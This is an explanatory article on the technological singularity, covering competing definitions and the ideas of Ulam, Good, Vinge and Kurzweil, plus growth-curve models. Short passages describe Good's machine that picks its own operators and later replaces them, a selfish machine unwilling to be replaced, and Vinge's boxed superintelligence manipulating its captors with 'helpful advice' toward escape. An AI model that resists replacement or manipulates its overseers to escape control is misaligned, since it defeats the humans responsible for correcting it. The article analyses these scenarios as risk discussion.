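# The technological singularity: its definitions and its relation to AGI and existential risk

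## What "singularity", "AGI" and "existential risk" each refer to

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence makes change so fast or so far-reaching that human life no longer resembles what came before. Writers disagree about what marks this point: machines surpassing human intelligence, a feedback loop in which machines build better machines, or the end of human control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People sometimes use all three terms for a single future event.

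"The singularity is here," wrote Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in *Import AI 477*, the newsletter in which he published his speech of 17 October to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. "Singularity" can refer here to a level of ability, a process or an outcome. The first reading is that machines now exist that are more intelligent than humans, which fits Clark's quotation from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge about progress driven by "greater-than-human intelligence". The second is Clark's own explanation, that AI is speeding up science and technology until humans struggle to keep pace. The third is that we have reached what Vinge, whom Clark also quotes on this, described as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

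Each reading calls for different evidence. One would test the claim about ability by comparing machines with people, task by task, and the claim about the process by measuring research over time. Most of Clark's evidence is of the second kind: AI contributions to mathematics, new drug candidates, and researchers at Anthropic who produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. None of it directly tests whether the old models of the world have stopped working.

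Other current uses also vary. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) uses the word for a turning point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) adds that AI passes beyond human control, and notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists two meanings in its glossary. In mathematics, a singularity is a quantity growing to infinity in a finite time, and in AI, it is the theoretical endpoint of unbounded, rapid progress. The paper observes that people now commonly use the word for the outcome of such progress even when no quantity would ever reach infinity. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals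 people intend) no longer use the term much, partly because people have used it so inconsistently.

### Working definitions

The related terms are steadier, though people argue over their edges too.

| Term | Working definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | An AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks | One system that can learn bookkeeping, plan a journey and write a letter of complaint about as well as an ordinary adult |
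| Superintelligence | An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains | One system that outdoes the world's chemists at chemistry, its lawyers at law, and so on through nearly every field |
| Recursive self-improvement | A process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round | A model invents a better training method, and the model that results invents a better one still |
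| Intelligence explosion | Recursive self-improvement strong enough to produce superintelligence quickly | New generations arrive after twelve months, then six, then three, each far abler than the last, until they surpass humans at nearly everything |
| Takeoff | The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence; "hard" if sudden, "soft" if gradual | A passage of two weeks is hard; one of twenty years is soft |
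| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential | An engineered virus that could kill everyone |

The threshold for AGI is in dispute. Genewein and colleagues place it at the median human on most cognitive tasks. They think today's models already exceed humans in many respects but are not yet general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Gizmodo reports that an early agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as an AI system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A narrow system that was excellent at placing advertisements might meet that definition, while a general system that its makers gave away for free would not.

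Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence than for AGI: the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could, in theory, match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that matched experts in every domain without surpassing them in any would fall between AGI and superintelligence. Physical and mathematical limits would still constrain even a superintelligence.

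*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines self-improvement as recursive when it increases the capacity to improve, not just performance on a task. If an AI system helps engineers build a stronger chess program, AI has improved AI, but the process is not recursive because the chess program cannot help with the next round. Recursive self-improvement also does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the process to be distributed across AI agents, human researchers, automatic evaluation and computing equipment, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. On that account, AI's growing share of research work does not by itself show that recursive self-improvement is happening. The summary of Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'* presents it only as a possibility, saying that AI is speeding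 up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop".

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much human work they permit. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a separate term, autonomous recursive self-improvement, for a process in which AI does much of the work with limited human direction. A laboratory whose staff still choose the experiments might therefore have recursive self-improvement in the looser sense but not in the stricter one.

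An intelligence explosion requires AI self-improvement to be fast as well as recursive. If successive rounds of improvement took twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months for gains of the same size, each system would still help to build the next, but progress would be slowing down. Genewein and colleagues argue that this might happen even if AI did all the research, because training runs and experiments would still take time, energy and money. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports a warning from AI pioneers who think the world is not ready for a rapid explosion.

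"Takeoff" describes the transition to superintelligence, whatever drives it. AISafety.info points out that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce a jump large enough for a hard takeoff, without recursive improvement. Recursive improvement can also start slowly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts what he calls a slow takeoff. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: recursive improvement, more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large collectives of AI agents.

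The definition of existential risk, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, does not mention AI, intelligence or speed. An asteroid could pose such a risk. A flood that killed a million people would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would recover, but a world dictatorship that could never end might be one even if nobody died. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at five percent believes that AI poses an existential risk, but also that it will probably not cause extinction.

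### Cause, mechanism and consequence

Any account of the singularity has to cover what starts the change, how it proceeds, and what it leads to. In a simple example, the cause is a company building an AGI. The mechanism is the AGI taking over the company's AI research, with each generation of systems designing a better one. The consequence could be that the last generation ends most disease, or that it takes control away from humans.

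Any step in this sequence can fail to lead to the next. The AGI might be no better at AI research than the people it replaced, or recursive self-improvement might happen and leave humans in charge. Scribner also separates the mechanism from its consequences, writing that the threshold of recursive self-improvement is not a danger by itself. Safety researchers fear its combination with rogue AI agents and a lack of human control.

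Most of the terms have a usual role in such a story. AGI tends to appear as a cause, recursive self-improvement as a mechanism, and human extinction as a consequence. Superintelligence is the outcome in accounts of takeoff, but the initial cause in accounts of what happens to humanity afterwards. "Singularity" has the least settled role, because writers have used it for the cause, the mechanism and the consequence.

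### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

If Ana says the singularity has begun and Ben says it has not, they may disagree only about what "singularity" means. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, defines a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term means. Chalmers's leading example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means to pass north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means to be in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so there is nothing left to dispute once the two senses are distinguished.

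For harder cases, Chalmers suggests barring the disputed word and checking whether the parties can still find a sentence that they disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. For questions of the form "What is X?", he suggests replacing the word with numbered versions, one for each side's definition. Ana's singularity-1 might be "AI has made research too fast for humans to follow", and Ben's singularity-2 "humans have lost control of their future". If both accept that singularity-1 has happened and singularity-2 has not, and they agree about what will follow, their dispute was verbal. If Ben thinks the speed-up in research is not real, or Ana thinks it will soon make humans lose control of their future, they have a substantive dispute, which they can now state without the word "singularity".

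People can also agree only in their wording. Kahn's list of people announcing the singularity includes Clark, whose case rests on science, and the founders of the payments company Stripe, which pointed to a surge in new businesses. They say much the same thing, but evidence against one claim need not count against the other.

Definitions still matter. Chalmers notes that the meaning of a word can have serious practical effects when a law or contract depends on it, and the $100 billion threshold for AGI was a contract term of this kind. Definitions also matter when they include a prediction. Sanders describes an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI outpaces human intelligence and "develops a need for self-preservation". Evidence that AI is improving very quickly is not evidence that it will develop this need, but a reader who accepts the definition may treat it as proof. The Stanford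 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a parallel example. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but not everyone agrees that capital punishment is murder, so an arguer who simply calls it murder has assumed the point in dispute.

A different fault occurs when a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. Logicians call this equivocation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" first means a stopping point and then a purpose. The same thing can happen with "singularity":

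1. The singularity has begun.
2. Once the singularity has begun, humans no longer control their future.
3. So humans no longer control their future.

If "singularity" keeps one meaning throughout, anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. But suppose the speaker defends the first premise with evidence that AI has made research too fast for humans to follow, and treats the second as true by definition because "singularity" there means the loss of human control. With the word removed, the premises become "AI has made research too fast for humans to follow" and "once humans have lost control of their future, they no longer control it". Both could be true while humans remain in control. To reach the conclusion, the speaker needs another premise, that humans lose control when research becomes too fast to follow. This prediction may be correct, but it needs its own evidence.

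The same slip can give false reassurance. Genewein and colleagues observe that frictions in natural systems typically slow a growth curve long before it could reach infinity. The curve can still level off far above human ability. Someone who concludes that there will be no singularity, and therefore nothing to fear from AI, is using "singularity" first in its mathematical sense and then as a name for every danger that AI could pose.

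## The first statements: von Neumann, Good and Vinge, 1958 to 1993

The different senses of "singularity" go back to its earliest uses. Later writers have borrowed mostly from a 1958 obituary, a 1965 paper on machine intelligence and a 1993 conference paper. Each gives a different cause for the coming change.

### An obituary from 1958

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who also worked on the theory of computing, died in February 1957. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". "Essential singularity" is a term from mathematics.

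In Ulam's account, the cause is technological progress in general. He gives no mechanism beyond the acceleration itself, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines. The consequence is an end to human affairs in their present form, which is a much weaker claim than an end to humanity. Hunters who foresaw cities, written law and wage labour could have described a point after which human affairs as they knew them could not continue, even though their descendants would live past it.

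The wording is Ulam's paraphrase. He puts quotation marks around von Neumann's preceding remark, that people may one day lose their present curiosity about science, but not around the sentence about the singularity, and he does not say who used the word. The sentence already has its final form in a draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, which is in the file of their letters (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Ulam warned that he had written the draft in haste, and Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word". The sentence is therefore good evidence that von Neumann talked about accelerating technology in roughly these terms, but poor evidence of what exactly he meant by "singularity", if he used the word at all.

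Von Neumann had also thought about machines that build better machines. In 1949 lectures quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he described a critical size for automata. An automaton below that size can build only automata simpler than itself, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and have greater potential. This is close to the later idea of an intelligence explosion, although complexity is not the same as intelligence. Ulam's article mentions the work on automata and von Neumann's belief, after the Second World War, that another calamity was extremely likely and would come almost immediately, but it links neither to the singularity.

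### Good's argument for an explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes alongside the computing pioneer Alan Turing during the war. He never used the word "singularity", as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, but he supplied the argument that most later accounts of recursive self-improvement repeat. The reasoning of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

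1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of every human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So people need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

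In Good's account, the first ultraintelligent machine starts a process in which machines design better machines. Human intelligence then falls far behind, and people no longer need to invent things.

Good's ultraintelligent machine fits the definition of superintelligence. In his argument, superintelligence starts the intelligence explosion, whereas in most modern accounts the explosion produces superintelligence. An AGI that only matched people would not meet his starting condition, but he expected the gap between such a machine and an ultraintelligent one to be small. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

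Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if the first ultraintelligent machine can design a better one, the better one may not be able to do the same just as quickly, or at all. Good's argument needs a further premise, which he does not state, that each improvement makes the next no harder.

In a simple model, each new machine is twice as good at design as the machine that designed it, and the first doubling takes sixteen months. The pace after that depends on how much work each further doubling requires.

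| Work required for each further doubling | Time taken by the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 16, 8, 4 and 2 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Twice as much as for the last one | 16, 16, 16 and 16 months | 5 years 4 months |
| Four times as much as for the last one | 16, 32, 64 and 128 months | 20 years |

In every row, each machine designs a better one, as Good says it could, but the rounds get shorter only where the work stays the same. If the work doubles each round, the machines keep improving at a steady rate and may still far surpass people. Good's argument needs only that the work grow more slowly than the machines' ability, since the rounds would then still get shorter. That is a factual claim about how hard machine design becomes, and no definition of "ultraintelligent" can settle it.

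Three years earlier, Good (1962) had considered part of the problem in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He used "explosive" to describe a development in science "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which does not require anything to become infinite. He argued from costs. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could build "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This argument gives some reason to expect a first step beyond human ability, but much less reason to expect a tenth such step.

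Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. In a note he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might have problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as a business can when it grows too large. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as the risk that a bigger head would make them top-heavy. An editor of the volume added that even a very good artificial intelligence might take a very long time to make progress on some scientific problems. If designing better machines were one of those problems, the explosion would stall.

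Good also wrote that a selfish machine might be able to design a much better successor but not want to be replaced by it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. If machines turned out to have a ceiling, his main hope for explosive progress was specially bred men and women. His guess for the date of the explosion was 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

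### The condition that later writers left out

Good's conclusion about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The earlier steps of his argument, including the explosion, do not depend on this condition. If there is an explosion and the machine is not docile, people still have to invent a means of control without the machine's help.

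From the beginning, Good had distinguished the explosion from its outcome. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an explosion would "clearly occur" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. The outcome, Utopia or the extermination of the human race, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good wrote that being ready to switch off the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

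Many people who quote Good's 1965 argument leave out its condition. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) ends the quotation at "need ever make", with a full stop and no ellipsis. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), which restates Good's argument more rigorously, stops at the same place. So does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), even though MIRI exists largely because of worries about controlling such machines. Barrat includes the missing words and notes how often others omit them. In the full paragraph, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good adds that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

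The cut removes the risk and leaves only a machine that does all of humanity's inventing from then on. Chalmers and MIRI discuss the dangers at length elsewhere in the same works. But Good put the promise and the risk in one sentence, and a reader who knows him only from these quotations could easily suppose that he made an optimistic argument and that other people added the worries later.

Good himself also drops the condition when he repeats the claim in his conclusion, in a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. There he writes that the machine "will be the last invention that man need make" because it will lead to an intelligence explosion, which "will transform society in an unimaginable way". "Unimaginable" adds a different consequence, a limit on what people can foresee. Good makes a similar point in the paper's opening paragraph, where he writes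 that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

That paragraph begins with another sentence, which Barrat says people usually omit: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998 Good wrote a short third-person autobiography for an award ceremony. According to Barrat, who obtained a copy, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He had reversed his view of the consequence, but nothing in the passage suggests that he had changed his mind about the cause or the mechanism.

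### Vinge's essay of 1993

Chalmers traces the term "singularity" to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge and credits a later essay with making it more widely known. Vinge presented that essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended".

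He names the cause outright: technology will create "entities with greater than human intelligence". He lists four ways in which this could happen:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
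- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Only the first of these is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under "intelligence amplification", which he thought was very likely an easier route than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He argued that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of all the projects he discussed and might bring about the Singularity first. Vinge's Singularity therefore does not require AGI. AGI would not quite be sufficient either, because a machine equal to a human would still have to lead to something more intelligent, though Vinge had "little doubt" that this would happen soon afterwards.

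Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. He expected humanity to be in a "Post-Human era" a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two.

Vinge's mechanism is close to Good's. He expects more intelligent minds to make faster progress, including by creating still more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals. He supports this by comparing human thought with evolution. Natural selection tries out solutions in the world over generations, while people can imagine the results of an action beforehand and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would, he argues, leave people as far behind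 as people have left other animals. The comparison makes one large jump in speed easier to believe, but whether each jump makes the next one easier is a separate question, as it was for Good.

Unlike Good in 1965, Vinge describes how the mechanism might fail. Some researchers thought that single neurons might do far more computation than most people believed. If so, the hardware of the time could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further gains. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would "wake up". Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

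Vinge thinks the human era could end without human extinction. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," he writes, and perhaps not the most frightening one. In the best case he can imagine, humans become their own successors, and those who prefer not to change are treated kindly. Even then the human era is over, because humans as they are now are no longer central.

Vinge quotes Good's condition that the machine be docile, but denies that anyone could rely on it. He says such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. To argue that confinement would fail, he asks the reader to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge argues that building rules into the machine would not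 work either, because strict rules would make it less able and competition would favour rivals without them. Because of the same competition, he thinks a law against building such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

The prisoner in this story escapes only because it thinks much faster than its captors. It never improves itself or designs a successor, so the danger comes from superhuman intelligence, the cause Vinge named, and would exist even without an intelligence explosion. The story assumes that the captors act on the prisoner's advice and cannot check it well enough to spot the trick.

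Sandberg comments that the essay "uses several meanings" of "singularity", although his own list of meanings places Vinge under only one of them, the prediction horizon. The essay contains at least four:

| What "the Singularity" refers to | Vinge's words | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of superhuman intelligence | "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" | Cause |
| Intelligence producing more intelligence | "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity" | Mechanism |
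| The failure of existing ways of understanding the world | "a point where our old models must be discarded" | Consequence |
| The loss of humanity's central place | "the passing of humankind from center stage" | Consequence |

Vinge calls two different things "the essence" of the Singularity, one a cause and the other a mechanism. The distinction matters if superhuman intelligence does not always bring everything else with it, as he expected it would. Suppose doctors gave a hundred people superhuman intelligence, by the biological route on Vinge's list, and none of them ever found a way to increase intelligence further. The Singularity would have happened in the first sense but not in the second. If those people also left the running of the world to everyone else, humankind would not have lost its central place either.

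Vinge excludes the meaning found in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. He quotes the sentence as an early appearance of the idea, but observes that von Neumann seems to have had normal technological progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, such progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

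## The singularity as a growth curve, from 1960 to current economic models

Unlike Vinge, some writers define the singularity by growth alone. They ask whether growth in a quantity such as population, knowledge or economic output keeps accelerating, regardless of who or what causes it. In the strictest version, the finite-time singularity, the quantity reaches infinity on a calculable date.

### A population curve that reached infinity in 2026

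In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had collected 24 estimates of world population, covering almost two thousand years, and found a curve that typically came within about 7 percent of them:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As the date approaches 2026.87, in mid-November 2026, the divisor shrinks towards zero and N grows towards infinity. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles roughly every time the remaining time halves, whereas an exponentially growing population always takes the same time to double. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under this formula the population would double about every thirty years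 in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humans were different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population could feed and protect itself better, so it would grow faster, which would make it larger still. On this account, people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

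The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the biologist Joel Cohen explains in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the time. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reads the paper as an argument from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, that people would have to limit the population deliberately if famine and disease no longer did. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, likewise thinks the paper pointed to a coming limit.

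The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population. The actual figures for 1960 and 1970 are World Bank data from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and those for 2020 and 2025 are from Statistics Times' *World population*. The world reached five billion people in 1987 and six billion in 1999.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
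| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The formula predicted world population well for three decades, and if anything its predictions were too low. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, finds that this was still true in 1994, and MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993. Sandberg, however, writes that the population has not fitted the curve since 1970.

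Both dates are defensible, because the growth rate fell below the formula's curve long before the total population did. Growth peaked in 1963 at over 2 percent a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula did not require 2 percent until about 1977, so for some years the population grew faster than the formula required and built up a lead that lasted until the 1990s. By 2020 the formula required more than 15 percent a year, and actual growth was below 1 percent.

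Cohen explains that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The paper had recommended a cut of almost exactly this size, but with a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring it about.

Michael Kremer's 1993 economic model, which Sandberg summarises, helps to show which step in the growth loop failed. Kremer assumes that more people produce more new technology, that better technology raises output, and that income per person stays at subsistence level, so all extra output supports extra people. Under these assumptions, the population grows at a rate proportional to its square and would reach infinity in a finite time. If richer parents do not have more children, extra output no longer leads to extra people, and the loop breaks even while technology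 keeps improving. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, links the slowdown in technological growth to the slowdown in population growth, and suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers.

### One equation, three outcomes

Many growth models reduce to one equation:

dX/dt = gX^φ

X is whatever is growing, dX/dt is the amount it gains per year, and g sets the starting pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the current level of X helps produce more of it. Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.02, so growth starts at 2 percent a year for every value of φ.

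| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinity |

When φ is 0.5, X keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. When φ is 1, the rate stays at 2 percent, which is exponential growth. When φ is 2, the rate rises in proportion to X, and X reaches infinity in year 50. Von Foerster's curve belongs in the last column, since its φ is about 2. The most optimistic version of Good's intelligence explosion belongs there too. Its doublings take 16, 8, 4 and 2 months, and if they continued in this pattern without end, they would all fit into 32 months.

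After ten years the three columns are still almost the same. Anyone measuring X with an error of a few percent could not tell which equation X follows, although one of them reaches infinity forty years later and the others never do. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on a fitted curve.

Whether a growth curve reaches infinity is a separate question from whether it will transform human life within a few decades. Any φ above 1 eventually produces an infinity, but it can take centuries. With the same starting values, a φ of 1.1 reaches infinity in year 500, and in year 50 X is only 2.87, slightly more than in the exponential case. Exponential growth never produces a mathematical singularity, but a quantity that doubles every month still grows more than four thousandfold in a year.

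### Kurzweil's law and the date of 2045

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to popularize the singularity, and his version is also a claim about growth. His "law of accelerating returns", described in a 2001 essay, holds that each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, provides better methods for creating the next. A particular technology reaches its limits, as shrinking transistors eventually must, but another replaces it and the overall trend continues. People also put more resources into the process as it becomes more effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

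As Sandberg sets out the mathematics, Kurzweil first assumes that technology advances at a speed proportional to the world's knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that speed. This is the equation above with φ equal to 1. Kurzweil then adds computing resources that grow exponentially on their own, which makes the growth of knowledge doubly exponential. The curve becomes very steep but has a finite value on every date, so it contains no mathematical singularity.

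Sandberg doubts that the second step is stable. Kurzweil gives no clear reason why computing resources should grow at their own steady pace when a more knowledgeable world could presumably afford more computers. Sandberg argues that if knowledge increased the supply of computing even slightly, the equations would produce an infinity after all.

Kurzweil discussed this point with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He found it hard to justify assuming that knowledge grows in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1, and thought a logarithm more defensible. He suggested that the internet does not become twice as valuable to him when its number of users doubles. If X grows at the rate X(1 + log X), the result is a double exponential, which stays finite. But squaring the logarithm is enough to make X reach infinity in a finite time. Nobody has data on the growth of human knowledge good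 enough to distinguish between the two cases.

Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity, so in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dated the Singularity by a threshold of computing power. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second and that of all human brains together at about 10^26. He projected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a year's spending of a trillion dollars would buy a billion times the power of all human brains. He therefore set the Singularity at 2045. He expected machines to match the combined power of human brains in the 2030s but did not count this as the Singularity, because he did not think it would yet change human life deeply enough.

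The date therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the trend. If computing power doubled every year, lowering the threshold from a billion times human brainpower to a million would bring the Singularity forward by ten years on the same trend. The calculation also assumes that more computing power increases intelligence correspondingly, which the growth curve cannot show.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his earlier forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He describes the Singularity as people merging with AI and multiplying their own computing power millions of times, and explains that he uses the word as a metaphor that does not imply infinite rates of change. In his work, "singularity" means the transformation of human life that exponential growth brings about, and AGI is an earlier stage in that process.

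### What an infinity in a model can mean

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the word "singularity" is misleading. The function 1/(1 − t) has a true mathematical singularity at t = 1, but 2^t has none, and many people who forecast a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, like that of 2^t.

Walsh also points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. If intelligence doubles every year on one scale, it rises by the same amount every year on a logarithmic scale, so its growth doesn't appear to accelerate. Computing power and money have natural units, but nobody has agreed on one for intelligence. A finite-time singularity would still appear on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that reaches infinity reaches infinity on the same date. It would not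 appear on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

Walsh argued that runaway growth is unlikely on any reasonable scale, partly because of diminishing returns. If each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the last one did, the system can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original ability. He still expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, but thought people might have to do much of the programming themselves, "painfully".

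Sandberg had already argued that an infinity in a model usually marks the point where the model stops applying and something it left out takes over. He was answering those who dismiss the idea of a singularity because nothing physical can become infinite. The theory of gravity also contains mathematical singularities, and physicists still use it. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

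The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen ruled out any φ above 1 because they considered infinite knowledge in a finite time impossible. Sandberg replies that a model does not have to hold for all time to be useful. For example, a curve with φ = 2 might describe the next thirty years accurately and fail after that.

World population is a good test of both positions. Von Foerster's curve was accurate for decades, and growth did enter a new regime well before the predicted infinity. But the formula did not predict that this regime would be slower growth, caused by smaller families. An infinity in a growth formula can show that a trend must break, but not how it will break or whether anyone will be harmed.

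A model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues, which Sandberg also covers, describes another way regimes might change. Wealth and innovation in cities rise faster than population, so growth accelerates towards infinity until resources run out. The city must then collapse or find an innovation that lifts the limit and starts a new cycle. Each cycle is shorter than the last, so the innovations must come faster and faster.

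The economist Robin Hanson found that world output over the past two million years fits a series of exponential periods, which involve no infinities, better than a single hyperbolic curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. On this account, something like a singularity has already happened at least twice, and each time growth became more than a hundred times faster. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between one and three weeks. Three periods are very little evidence for predicting another jump, but they show that growth can change human life completely without accelerating continuously.

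### Models in which AI does the research

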